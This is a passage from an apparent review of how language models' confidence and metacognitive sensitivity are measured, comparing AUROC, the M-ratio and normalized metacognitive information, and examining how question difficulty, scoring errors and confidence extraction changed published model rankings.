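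To test whether the score was independent of task performance, they measured GPT-3.5 on eight datasets covering mathematics, common sense, logic, medicine and ethics. They compared metrics by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across datasets divided by the mean). For plain verbalized confidence, the coefficient was 73% for AUROC, 63% for ECE, 40% for the Brier score and 0.9% for their ratio. They conclude that the ratio separates metacognitive from cognitive ability.

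Stability is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a metric that returned the same number for every dataset would be even more stable. The ratio also varied less than we would expect from chance alone. The datasets on global facts and business ethics come from MMLU subjects with 100 test questions each, which would give about 600 two-option questions. Even if all 600 were independent, the standard error of d' alone would be at least 5% of its value. The ratio should therefore differ between datasets by more than 1%, even if the model's true efficiency were identical on all of them. Until someone explains this, we can't take the stability as a sign that the method works.

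Comparing models is also complicated because the ratio depended more on how confidence was extracted than on which model was tested. Averaged over three extraction methods, the ratio was 0.32 for LLaMA2-70B, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4. But for GPT-4 alone, it was 0.36 with plain verbalized confidence and 0.72 with agreement among repeated answers.

Rewriting the questions is still a better fix than relabeling the answers, because it takes task performance and confidence from different parts of the data. But it measures confidence on a different task. A model may have high confidence that A is better than B without being able to produce A unprompted, and it may reject one wrong option easily but not another. An open-ended question would need an invented wrong answer, and the score would depend on how plausible that answer was.

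### Normalized metacognitive information

An alternative is to ask how much a confidence value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, measures this in bits. If a share *q* of answers is correct, the uncertainty about a randomly chosen answer is its entropy:

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Entropy is 1 bit when half the answers are right, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The researcher calculates it once for all answers and once within each confidence group, then averages the group values, weighted by size. The difference is the information that confidence provides. Dividing by the original entropy gives the normalized version:

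normalized metacognitive information = (entropy of correctness − average entropy within confidence groups) ÷ entropy of correctness

For Model A, 80% of all answers are right, so the original entropy is 0.722 bits. Entropy is 0.391 bits in the group with 95% confidence, where 92.3% of answers are right, and 0.985 bits in the group with 60% confidence, where 57.1% are right. The weighted average is 0.65 × 0.391 + 0.35 × 0.985 = 0.599 bits. Confidence therefore removes 0.123 of the original 0.722 bits, which gives a score of 0.17. Model C also scores 0.17 because it sorts its answers into the same groups. Model B scores 0. A model whose confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would score 1.

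The calculation needs only a confidence group and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, so it works for open questions as well as two-choice ones. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* disagrees because Dayan developed the measure for two-choice tasks, and proposes a generalization based on the full table of truths, answers and confidence ratings. That version requires a fixed list of possible truths, which open questions lack. One of its printed formulas also rewards task performance. It would give Model B 0.28 bits on the yes-or-no version of the test, although Model B's confidence never varies. Dayan's original measure is simpler and safer for answers already marked right or wrong.

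Like the resolution term of the Brier score, the measure does not depend on which confidence level goes with which result. Dayan presents this as an advantage over meta-d'. However, a model that gave its highest confidence to its wrong answers could score 1, and an operator who withheld its low-confidence answers would withhold the right ones. A researcher should therefore check that accuracy rises with confidence before reporting the score.

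Normalized information can also rank models differently from AUROC when their accuracy is the same. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 answers right, with low confidence in six of its errors and high confidence in everything else. Its AUROC is 0.65, below Model A's 0.75, but its normalized information is 0.21, above Model A's 0.17. Its normalized information is higher because every low-confidence answer is wrong, and the measure gives much weight to such certainty. In Cacioli's data, where normalized information replaced the M-ratio, it ranked four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions.

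### Small samples and the shuffling correction

In a small sample, confidence appears informative even when it is not. If a model assigned confidence at random, some confidence groups would still have a higher share of right answers than others by luck. These chance differences all lower the average entropy within groups, so they don't cancel out. For *N* answers and *k* confidence groups, the average bias is about (*k* − 1) ÷ (1.39 × *N*) bits. With 100 answers, 80% of them right, this adds about 0.01 to the normalized score for two groups and about 0.09 for ten.

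To correct the bias, a researcher shuffles the confidence values among the answers. This destroys any real link between confidence and correctness but keeps the number of right answers and the size of every confidence group, so any information that remains is due to chance. The researcher repeats the shuffle many times (Cacioli used 2,000) and subtracts the average shuffled estimate from the original one. For Model A, the correction lowers the score from 0.17 to about 0.16. The shuffled results also show how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the observed one.

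The number of groups affects the true score as well as the bias. Dayan reanalysed an experiment in which people reported confidence on a nearly continuous scale, and found that the measured information rose on average as the number of groups increased from two to ten. He treats this as a strength, because a person who can distinguish 82% from 88% confidence knows more than one who can't, and meta-d' normally doesn't measure that difference. Moving the boundaries between groups also changes the score. In one simulation with four groups, it changed the information from 0.10 to 0.12 bits. Dayan placed the boundaries in the human data to maximize the score on the same data, which tends to inflate the score, and he suggests cross-validation for future work. Researchers who compare language models should fix the number of groups and the rule for their boundaries in advance.

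### Normalizing does not remove accuracy

Dividing by the entropy of correctness adjusts for how little uncertainty there is to remove when a model is very accurate, but the score still depends on accuracy. The table shows a model that always gives high confidence to 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones.

| Accuracy | AUROC | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
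| 80% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The score falls because a low-confidence answer is less likely to be wrong when errors are rarer. Such an answer is wrong 75% of the time at 50% accuracy, but only 14% of the time at 95% accuracy. The user does learn less from the confidence attached to a single answer, but a researcher comparing models with different accuracy could mistake the decline for a loss of metacognitive sensitivity.

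The normalized information score also does not measure efficiency in the sense of the M-ratio, although Dayan calls it efficiency. For the ideal observer of signal detection theory, it is about 0.06 at a d' of 1 and 0.19 at a d' of 2. The score rises because the observer has more evidence at the higher d', even though it uses all its evidence in both cases. Dayan's other normalization allows for this by dividing the information in confidence by the amount an ideal observer with the same d' would provide. In the human data he analysed, the result agreed closely with the M-ratio. But it requires d', so like the M-ratio, it cannot be used for open questions.

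## Telling one's own errors from hard questions

None of the metrics so far can distinguish a model that detects its own errors from one that detects which questions are hard, so Model A's apparent sensitivity could come entirely from a mix of easy and hard questions.

### How pooling creates apparent sensitivity

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It reports 95% confidence on every easy question and 60% on every hard one.

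| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 60% | 55 | 45 | 0.50 |
| All | 95% or 60% | 150 | 50 | 0.77 |

Within each group, the model is equally confident in all its answers, so AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the groups adds pairs that combine an easy question with a hard one. In 4,275 of these mixed pairs, the model got the easy question right and the hard one wrong. In the other 275, it got the hard one right and the easy one wrong. The model is therefore more confident in the right answer in 94% of the mixed pairs. Mixed pairs make up 61% of all pairs and account for the whole rise in AUROC from 0.5 to 0.77.

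Other metrics rise for the same reason. The resolution term of the Brier score goes from 0 in each group to 0.04 in the pooled data, and normalized metacognitive information goes from 0 to 0.21.

A similar pattern appears in real data. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. The models saw a document with a false answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence had a correlation of 0.305 with the subject's fame across all questions, but −0.005 among the obscure subjects. The overall correlation came entirely from the difference between the two halves, because models tended to write 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence still had a correlation of 0.134 with whether the model had known the fact before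 it saw the document, which is a weak sign of self-knowledge. But the false document may have influenced the ratings, so they are not a clean measure of confidence in an answer.

### Whether recognizing difficulty counts as metacognition

Recognizing hard questions is useful in itself to an operator. In the example, withholding the answers with 60% confidence raises accuracy from 75% to 95%. People also judge their answers partly by how hard the question seems. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research in which people infer their confidence from cues, including how often similar tasks went well before. A student who doubts a proof because such proofs have often gone wrong is judging their own work reasonably.

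The argument against counting it as metacognition is that an outside observer could do the same. A teacher who had never seen the model's answers could sort the 200 questions into easy and hard, and the operator could withhold the same 100 answers without asking the model anything. Moran and Whiting therefore define "individuated metacognition" more narrowly, as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on particular questions, beyond any signal that models share, and without attempting the task.

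Whether a question is hard depends on who is answering it. Psychometricians define a question's difficulty relative to a population of solvers, and *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes that few researchers have examined how this differs from a model's confidence. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how hard questions were for students predicted the models' own errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A question can be hard for students and easy for a language model, so knowing what students find hard does little to help find a model's errors.

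### Varied difficulty in human experiments

In the contrast experiment that Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed, mixing all the contrasts raised people's AUROC by 0.034. Mixing three neighbouring contrasts gave scores between those for one contrast and those for all. Equalizing the number of trials did not remove the effect. The inflation was larger for people who had seen more varied contrasts (correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 across the five measures).

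People who scored worse at a single contrast also tended to have seen more varied contrasts (correlations of −0.58 to −0.65). Pooling trials across contrasts would therefore tend to hide real differences between people, because it would raise the lower scores more. If every trial were either impossible or trivial, everyone would appear equally good. A benchmark that combines very easy and very hard questions could make language models look alike for the same reason.

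### Twenty models with a shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (May 2026) asked 20 models yes-or-no questions to test whether a model's confidence contains anything specific to that model. The problems came from six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming.

Ordinary correlations would understate how far the models agree. If one model says "yes" to 80 of 100 questions and another says "yes" to only 40 of those 80, both could be ranking the questions by difficulty in the same order but applying different cut-offs. Their ordinary correlation is still only 0.41. Moran and Whiting instead used *tetrachoric correlation*, which assumes a model answers "yes" when a normally distributed signal passes that model's cut-off. It estimates the correlation between the models' signals, which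 is 1 in this example.

Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to look for common signals behind these correlations. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions given without their source passages, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. General and legal knowledge needed three or four factors. The method's assumptions failed on mathematics and programming, so they treat those results as exploratory.

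The models also tended to succeed on the same questions, but the shared signal in their confidence only roughly predicted which ones. On SQuAD, the main confidence factor and the main performance factor correlated at 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all models agreed. Removing extreme cases lowers most correlations, so part of this fall is a statistical effect.

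Their more direct test compares models in pairs. For each question, they calculated how much two models differed in confidence and in results. If a model's confidence reflects knowledge specific to that model, the more confident model should be right more often on the questions where the two differ. They measured this relationship with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and 0.072 on MathBench, their name for another set of mathematics problems.

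These values are small partly because the models' shared sense of difficulty cancels out when one model's confidence is subtracted from another's. Moran and Whiting checked this by shuffling the questions separately for each model, keeping its confidence paired with its results, so that nothing could cancel. Tau was then clearly higher on every benchmark except MathBench, which suggests that most of what confidence predicts is common to all the models.

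Even the small remaining signal can arise without self-knowledge relative to other models. Suppose one of the two models being compared always answers "no" and always fails. The differences between them then depend only on the other model's confidence and results, so tau is positive whenever that model's confidence is informative at all. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared everywhere except on MathBench.

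On MathBench, the signal appeared mainly in pairs where one model was trained to reason at length and the other was not. The median tau in those pairs was 0.129, and the signal was not significant in pairs of the same type. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition because the model used the ability it was supposed to assess. That exclusion suits their definition but would be too strict for type 2 confidence, which is by definition reported after an attempt at the question.

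### What yes-or-no confidence can miss

Most of these judgments were forecasts made before the model answered, so the study is weaker evidence about whether models can detect errors in answers they have already given. A single "yes" also doesn't show whether a model's confidence is 55% or 95%. To measure confidence more finely, Moran and Whiting asked one model per benchmark, and two on SQuAD, the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's confidence.

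In six of the seven cases, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgments did, and the seventh was practically a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, AUROC was 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for the model itself. But averaging over many models also reduces noise, so the group's advantage doesn't prove that the individual model lacked private knowledge.

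On legal questions, Gemini Flash's own yes-or-no judgments had an AUROC of 0.474. A simple classifier reached 0.788 using features of the question and of the wording in the model's reasoning about its confidence, so these features contained information that the yes-or-no replies did not.

Models' internal states provide clearer evidence of private knowledge, at least about facts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some used the model's own internal state as it read the question, and others used a different model's. On the full tests, the other model's state usually worked about as well. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

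Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own state predicted its success better than the other model's state did, by about 5%, in all nine comparisons. It had no advantage in mathematics. The difference on factual questions had not appeared in the full tests because difficulty shared by both models dominated the results.

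A model may have private knowledge of whether its answers are right even when an outside model predicts this well. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right, after both had trained for the task. But a stronger model may know the right answer itself, which would help it predict even if Llama had private information about its own answers.

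### English and 16 African languages

Whether AUROC differs between languages can also depend on the choice of questions. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared token-probability confidence in English and 16 African languages. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions translated from English. Across seven models, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was half that in English.

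Randomly discarding correct English answers until accuracy matched did not reduce the gap, and AUROC would not be expected to change under this procedure. Grimbly then changed which English questions were compared, measuring difficulty by the error rates of 5,226 other models.

| Comparison | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Hardest English questions, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
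| The same hardest questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.101 to −0.001 |
| English questions reweighted until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 to +0.057 |
| Within tenths of equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

Reweighting gives harder English questions more influence, which equalizes accuracy but not difficulty. It closes the gap because confidence on hard English questions also ranks answers poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth.

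The comparison at equal difficulty instead averages the AUROCs calculated separately within ten groups of questions, and most of the gap remains. When Grimbly repeated this comparison with difficulty scores from the other models in the study and with different weights for the groups, between 54% and 91% of the original gap remained.

This still doesn't establish that the models are worse at judging their answers in African languages, because the groups are equally difficult only in English. Accuracy was lower in the African languages in nearly every group, and the gap in AUROC had a correlation of 0.86 with the gap in accuracy. On individual questions, accuracy in English and in the African languages correlated at only 0.35, so English difficulty is a poor guide to which questions are hard in the other languages.

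Whatever the explanation, an operator who requires a model's error rate in an African language to be no higher than its error rate in English can let it answer only 7.6% of the questions. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, the model could answer 51%.

### Subjects and model generations in the atlas

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* compares subjects instead of languages. It uses six groups of 250 MMLU questions, and its current version omits confidence values produced by a parser instead of the models. Mean AUROC across the 33 models was highest on applied and professional subjects, at 0.750. Factual recall, social subjects and the humanities scored between 0.688 and 0.703, natural science 0.662 and formal reasoning 0.655. The lead of applied subjects was statistically reliable over every group except factual recall, and no other differences between groups were reliable.

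A wider spread of difficulty within the applied subjects, which include law, medicine and accounting, could explain this lead, because a model might recognize that some of these questions are much harder than others. Comparing average accuracy can't rule this out. It only rules out easier questions as the explanation, since models were least accurate on applied subjects (82.8%) and most accurate on the humanities (92.2%).

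Results for one model in one subject group are much less reliable, because they rest on a median of 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. The atlas tests reliability by splitting the questions randomly in half. Models' overall AUROCs in the two halves had a correlation of 0.87, but an individual model's pattern across the six groups had a median correlation of only 0.16, so a chart of one model's strengths and weaknesses by subject is mostly noise.

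Comparing two generations of a model on the same questions avoids differences in the question mix. The atlas examines how the newer model responded to the questions that the older model got wrong with at least 70% confidence.

| Models | AUROC | Confident errors of the older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
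| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |

Gemma 4's AUROC rose mainly because it stopped making most of these errors. Its confidence in its remaining errors hardly fell, and it reported an average confidence of 91% on 32 questions that it got wrong and the older model got right. The atlas attributes Opus's rise to better monitoring, because Opus 4.5 still made most of the errors but was less confident in them. The atlas's selection of questions probably doesn't explain this fall in confidence, since the same selection produced no fall between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

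However, Opus 4.5's confidence fell by almost the same amount on the questions it now got right (from 85.7% to 77.9%) as on those it still got wrong (from 89.1% to 81.2%). Within this set, then, the drop in confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Opus 4.5 may have become better at recognizing questions that are hard for it, which improves AUROC over the whole test, without becoming better at telling which of them it had got wrong.

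### Four ways to control for difficulty

The remedies have different effects on the example of 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

| Remedy | AUROC in the example |
|---|---|
| Use only questions of one difficulty | 0.50 |
| Reweight, counting each hard question twice | 0.71 |
| Average the AUROCs within difficulty groups | 0.50 |
| Compare with a prediction from difficulty alone | 0.77 for both |

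*Matching questions* is the simplest remedy. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single difficulty level or, failing that, scoring each level separately and averaging. But an accurate model makes few errors at each level. If it gets 90% of 1,500 questions right, it makes 150 errors, an average of 15 per level across ten levels. Most of them will be in the hardest levels.

*Reweighting* changes the mix of questions but keeps them all, so a model can still gain from recognizing which questions are hard. It can also make the data much less informative. For the two largest models in Grimbly's study, the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size for the English questions was only 7–8% of their actual number. In about a third of the bootstrap samples, the procedure found no weights that matched accuracy.

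*Within-group AUROC* compares only questions of similar difficulty. Zhang and colleagues group questions by how many other models solved them, and weight each group by its number of pairs of right and wrong answers, so that a group with two errors doesn't count as much as a group with 200. The result still depends on the difficulty scores. Broad groups still mix easier and harder questions, while scores based on models very similar to the tested one can remove real self-knowledge along with difficulty, because such models make many of the same errors. If the scores measured the tested model's own chance of success on each question, its confidence would have only luck left to predict.

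*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) controls for difficulty by asking the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer a question correctly. This control will miss much of what makes questions hard for the model if these estimates are as weakly related to the model's own errors as its estimates for students were.

A *difficulty-only baseline* measures how well an observer could predict whether a model's answers are right without seeing its confidence. Zhang and colleagues report figures that can serve as one, from four models on six benchmarks of reasoning, coding and questions about images. They predicted whether each answer was right from the model's success rate on earlier questions. The average AUROC was 0.679 when those questions came from the same subject and 0.732 when they were the most similar in meaning. Verbalized confidence alone averaged 0.747,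 barely better than the success rate on similar questions.

Confidence contributed more than that small difference suggests. Zhang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.820 with a method that selected earlier questions by both similarity and stated confidence, and learned from past results which features mattered. Removing stated confidence from this method lowered AUROC by about 0.08, and by about 0.12 on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The models' confidence therefore contained information that their record on similar questions did not. A researcher who uses a difficulty baseline should measure how much adding confidence improves the baseline's predictions, because two predictors with nearly the same AUROC can identify different errors.

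## Published findings that changed with the metric or its inputs

A ranking of language models can change when researchers switch metrics, mark the answers differently, or obtain the confidence values in another way. Switching metrics alone sometimes makes no difference. For example, Dai and Wang's six models ranked in the same order under AUROC and their version of the M-ratio. But when Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top-ranked confidence scores changed on most of their datasets. Published work on language models contains several larger reversals, and the metric caused only some of them.

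### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean designed an experiment to show that AUROC can make better task performance look like better metacognition. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. The models decided whether a phrase was positive or negative (task A), whether a sentence came from speech or writing (task B), and whether someone had deleted a "the" (task C). For each of at least 10,000 items per task, the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

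| Model | Task | d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | B | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | C | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | A | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | B | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | C | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | A | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | B | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | C | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

AUROC mostly followed d', with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine rows. By AUROC, GPT-5 was much better at assessing its answers on task A than on task B, but its d' was also much higher on task A, and its M-ratio hardly differed between the tasks. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on task A to 0.57 on task C, with no significant difference in M-ratio. Mistral's M-ratio, however, fell from 0.90 to 0.69 along with its AUROC, so task performance alone does not explain its weaker AUROC on task C.

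Servajean and Servajean found that AUROC and M-ratio can rank the same two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on task A had a higher AUROC than Mistral on task B (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), which they attribute to Mistral's lower d'. Their results contain two more reversals that are at least as clear. GPT-5 on task B and GPT-5 on task C both had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on task A but a lower AUROC, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The choice of metric alone causes these reversals, because both scores come from the same replies and labels. But all three compare different models on different tasks, which someone choosing a model would rarely need to do.

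Lower task performance probably explains only part of the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral. The models used all five confidence ratings on task A but fewer on the other tasks, where Mistral used essentially two. Using fewer ratings creates ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5, while the meta-d' fit allows for where the cut-offs between ratings fall. With finely graded ratings, an ideal observer with DeepSeek's meta-d' on task A would have an AUROC of about 0.83, close to DeepSeek's actual 0.80. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d' on task B would have an AUROC of about 0.77, well above Mistral's actual 0.67. The gap would shrink from 0.14 to 0.06, so Mistral's coarse ratings may account for more than half of it.

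Within a single task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed. On task B, both ranked GPT-5 first, Mistral second and DeepSeek third, even though DeepSeek had the highest d'. On task C, GPT-5 led on both, although its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to meet Servajean and Servajean's threshold for practical importance. On task A, GPT-5 scored higher than Mistral on AUROC but lower on the M-ratio, though the AUROC difference was negligible and the M-ratio difference was not significant.

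The settings also differed between models, which affects both metrics. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. Wrong labels could also affect the results on task A, where the labels came from human judgments and the models agreed with them about 95% of the time. If 1% of the labels were wrong, up to a fifth of the recorded errors could be correct answers.

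### One set of trivia answers and three rankings

Cacioli has published three versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, all using the same 224,000 answers from four open models, which each answered 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures. The main results cover 5,000 of these questions at a temperature of 1, with average token log-probability as the confidence measure.

Version 1 of Cacioli's paper, from March 2026, reported that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the four models in opposite orders. In version 2, dated 15 July, Cacioli withdrew the M-ratio as unsuited to open questions and replaced it with normalized metacognitive information, which ranked the models in the same order as AUROC. The inversion therefore came from misapplying the M-ratio and was not evidence against AUROC. Cacioli had preregistered the hypotheses in terms of the M-ratio, but this did not prevent the mistake.

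In version 2, the four models' ranking by normalized information was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Mistral-Instruct had the lowest accuracy (42.7%) and the most informative confidence (0.328), while Gemma-2-Instruct had the highest accuracy (60.0%) and the least informative confidence (0.143). Cacioli suggested that an accurate model's remaining errors are near misses, which are harder to detect. But with only four models, a perfect reversal has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random. Cacioli also stated that the order of the models was the same on a second set of questions, but the figures for that set show the two Llama models in the opposite order.

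Version 3 appeared later in July with labels from the corrected scoring program, which recognizes more of the right answers inside longer sentences. With the correction, Mistral fell from first to third in normalized information, behind both Llama models. The table compares versions 2 and 3 on the four subjects that both report.

| Subject | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Gemma-2-Instruct |
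|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and politics | 0.308 to 0.192 | 0.278 to 0.297 | 0.261 to 0.244 | 0.127 to 0.143 |
| Arts and literature | 0.337 to 0.213 | 0.330 to 0.324 | 0.326 to 0.314 | 0.194 to 0.191 |
| Geography | 0.315 to 0.184 | 0.260 to 0.284 | 0.248 to 0.241 | 0.065 to 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.286 to 0.148 | 0.240 to 0.256 | 0.162 to 0.140 | 0.084 to 0.079 |

Mistral's scores fell by 37% to 48%, while no other score changed by more than 0.024. The wrong labels had made Mistral's confidence look more informative. Random mistakes would make it look less informative, so the effect depends on which answers the scoring program gets wrong. Suppose it marks eight of Model A's right answers as wrong. If all eight have 60% confidence, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and normalized information from 0.17 to 0.32. If six have 95% confidence and two have 60%, the same proportions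 as among all of Model A's right answers, AUROC falls to 0.68 and normalized information to 0.09.

Something like the first case probably happened to Mistral. If its correct answers in long sentences also had low average log-probabilities, its confidence would have seemed to track errors when it partly reflected answer length. Comparing metrics would not have revealed this, because AUROC and normalized information both rank Mistral first with the old labels and third with the new ones.

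The relationship with accuracy also mostly disappeared. The rank correlation between accuracy and normalized information went from −1 to −0.80 on the main set of questions and to 0 on the second set. With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time. Version 3 therefore withdraws the claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence.

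Other results held after the correction. For three of the four models, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but changed normalized information by less than 0.03. For Llama-3-Base, normalized information changed by about 0.10. The link between informative confidence and the benefit of abstaining became stronger. Ranking the four models by accuracy gained at 50% coverage now gave the same order as ranking them by normalized information or by AUROC. In version 2, the rank correlation between accuracy gain and normalized information was 0.80.

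Version 2 attributed the agreement between AUROC and normalized information to the four models' similar accuracy, which made the uncertainty about correctness nearly equal for all of them. With the corrected labels, that uncertainty differed by as much as 23% on the second set of questions, but the two metrics still ranked the models identically.

These rankings are not final, because the corrected program's remaining error rate varies between models by a factor of 2.4. Version 3 also retains some text from version 2, including the claim that Mistral benefits most from abstaining, which the corrected results contradict.

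### What a survey took from version 1

In their July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues cite version 1 for the finding that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders. They also repeat its advice to prefer models with a high M-ratio when an application depends on confidence. Versions 2 and 3 support neither the finding nor the advice, though Liu and colleagues may have written the passage before version 2 appeared.

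The survey also argues that a model with a lower M-ratio would do worse at selective answering than a less accurate model with a higher one. This doesn't follow even on two-choice tasks, where the M-ratio does apply. Of Maniscalco and Lau's two observers, the one with the lower ratio was the better choice for an operator.

Another version 1 finding in the survey has held up better. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3-Instruct had a slightly lower M-ratio than Llama-3-Base, particularly in science. Version 3, which uses a different metric and corrected labels, still shows the instruct model behind in science, with normalized information of 0.140 compared with 0.256 for the base model. This was the largest gap in any of the six subjects. But the instruct model scored higher on popular culture and sports, and one pair of models is too little evidence that instruction tuning harms metacognition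 in science.

### Confidence values that the model never gave

An error in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* lowered GPT-oss-120B's AUROC from 0.800 to 0.530. The program that read the models' replies entered a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one, which happened on 980 of this model's 1,500 questions. Version 1 of the atlas treated these values as the model's own and described near-chance sensitivity combined with unusually variable confidence as a distinct kind of failure. Version 2 removed the 980 values, along with two answers that the program could not read, and recalculated AUROC from the other 518 questions.

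AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which explains the size of the drop. GPT-oss-120B was right about 90% of the time whether or not the program found a confidence value, so real values were about equally common among right and wrong answers. About 35% of each group had one, and the rest had 50s, so only about 12% of the pairs compared two real values. If those pairs have an AUROC of 0.80 and all the others average 0.50, the total is 0.54, close to the published 0.530.

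A different metric would not have avoided the problem. Assigning 50% confidence to 980 answers, 90% of them right, would alone add about 0.26 to expected calibration error. Counting how often each confidence value occurred in the raw replies would have exposed the error, because GPT-oss-120B never wrote 50.

The corrected AUROC is not fully comparable with those of other models. Confidence was missing more often for factual recall (74% of questions) than for natural science (59%), which changed the mix of questions that remained. The remaining questions also include only about 54 errors. Version 1 compared GPT-oss-120B with the much smaller GPT-oss-20B, whose AUROC is 0.793, and concluded that training mattered more than size. Version 2 withdraws this conclusion.

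Some extraction errors have little effect on the metric. For DeepSeek-R1, the program sometimes took a confidence value from the model's reasoning instead of its final reply. On the 82 questions where the two values differed, average confidence was 82.0 in the reasoning and 87.4 in the reply. Using the values from the reply changed AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.766.

Repeating a test can change a model's AUROC by at least as much as many of the differences between models in published tables. GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions twice, three months apart, with the same prompt and settings. For 98.5% of the questions, its answers were either right in both runs or wrong in both, but the correlation between its confidence values was only 0.71, and AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759. GLM-5 made few errors, so small changes in its confidence on them could move the score.

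How a model expresses its confidence can matter even more. Twenty of the models in the atlas also took a separate test of 524 questions, in which they decided after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The rank correlation between the models' AUROCs on the two tests was zero. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers on the separate test, although its verbalized confidence in the atlas was among the more informative. The 1B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models passed a check of their keep-or-withdraw decisions, but their verbalized confidence had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57. The tests differed in both their questions and the form of the confidence report, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the disagreement.

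### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang isolated the effect of the prompt in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets. The original prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang kept the guesses, their labels and the verbalized probabilities fixed, and calculated token-probability confidence for each guess in several contexts, including after the question alone and after the original prompt. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

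| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

Whether token probability or verbalized confidence is the better measure depends on both the prompt and the metric. When the prompt is only the question, token probability has the better ECE, but verbalized confidence has the better AUROC and AURC. With the original prompt, token probability is better on all three.

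The two token-probability measures had almost the same average ECE, although confidence was far too low in one and far too high in the other. Average confidence was 0.149 after the question alone, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, average confidence was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20.

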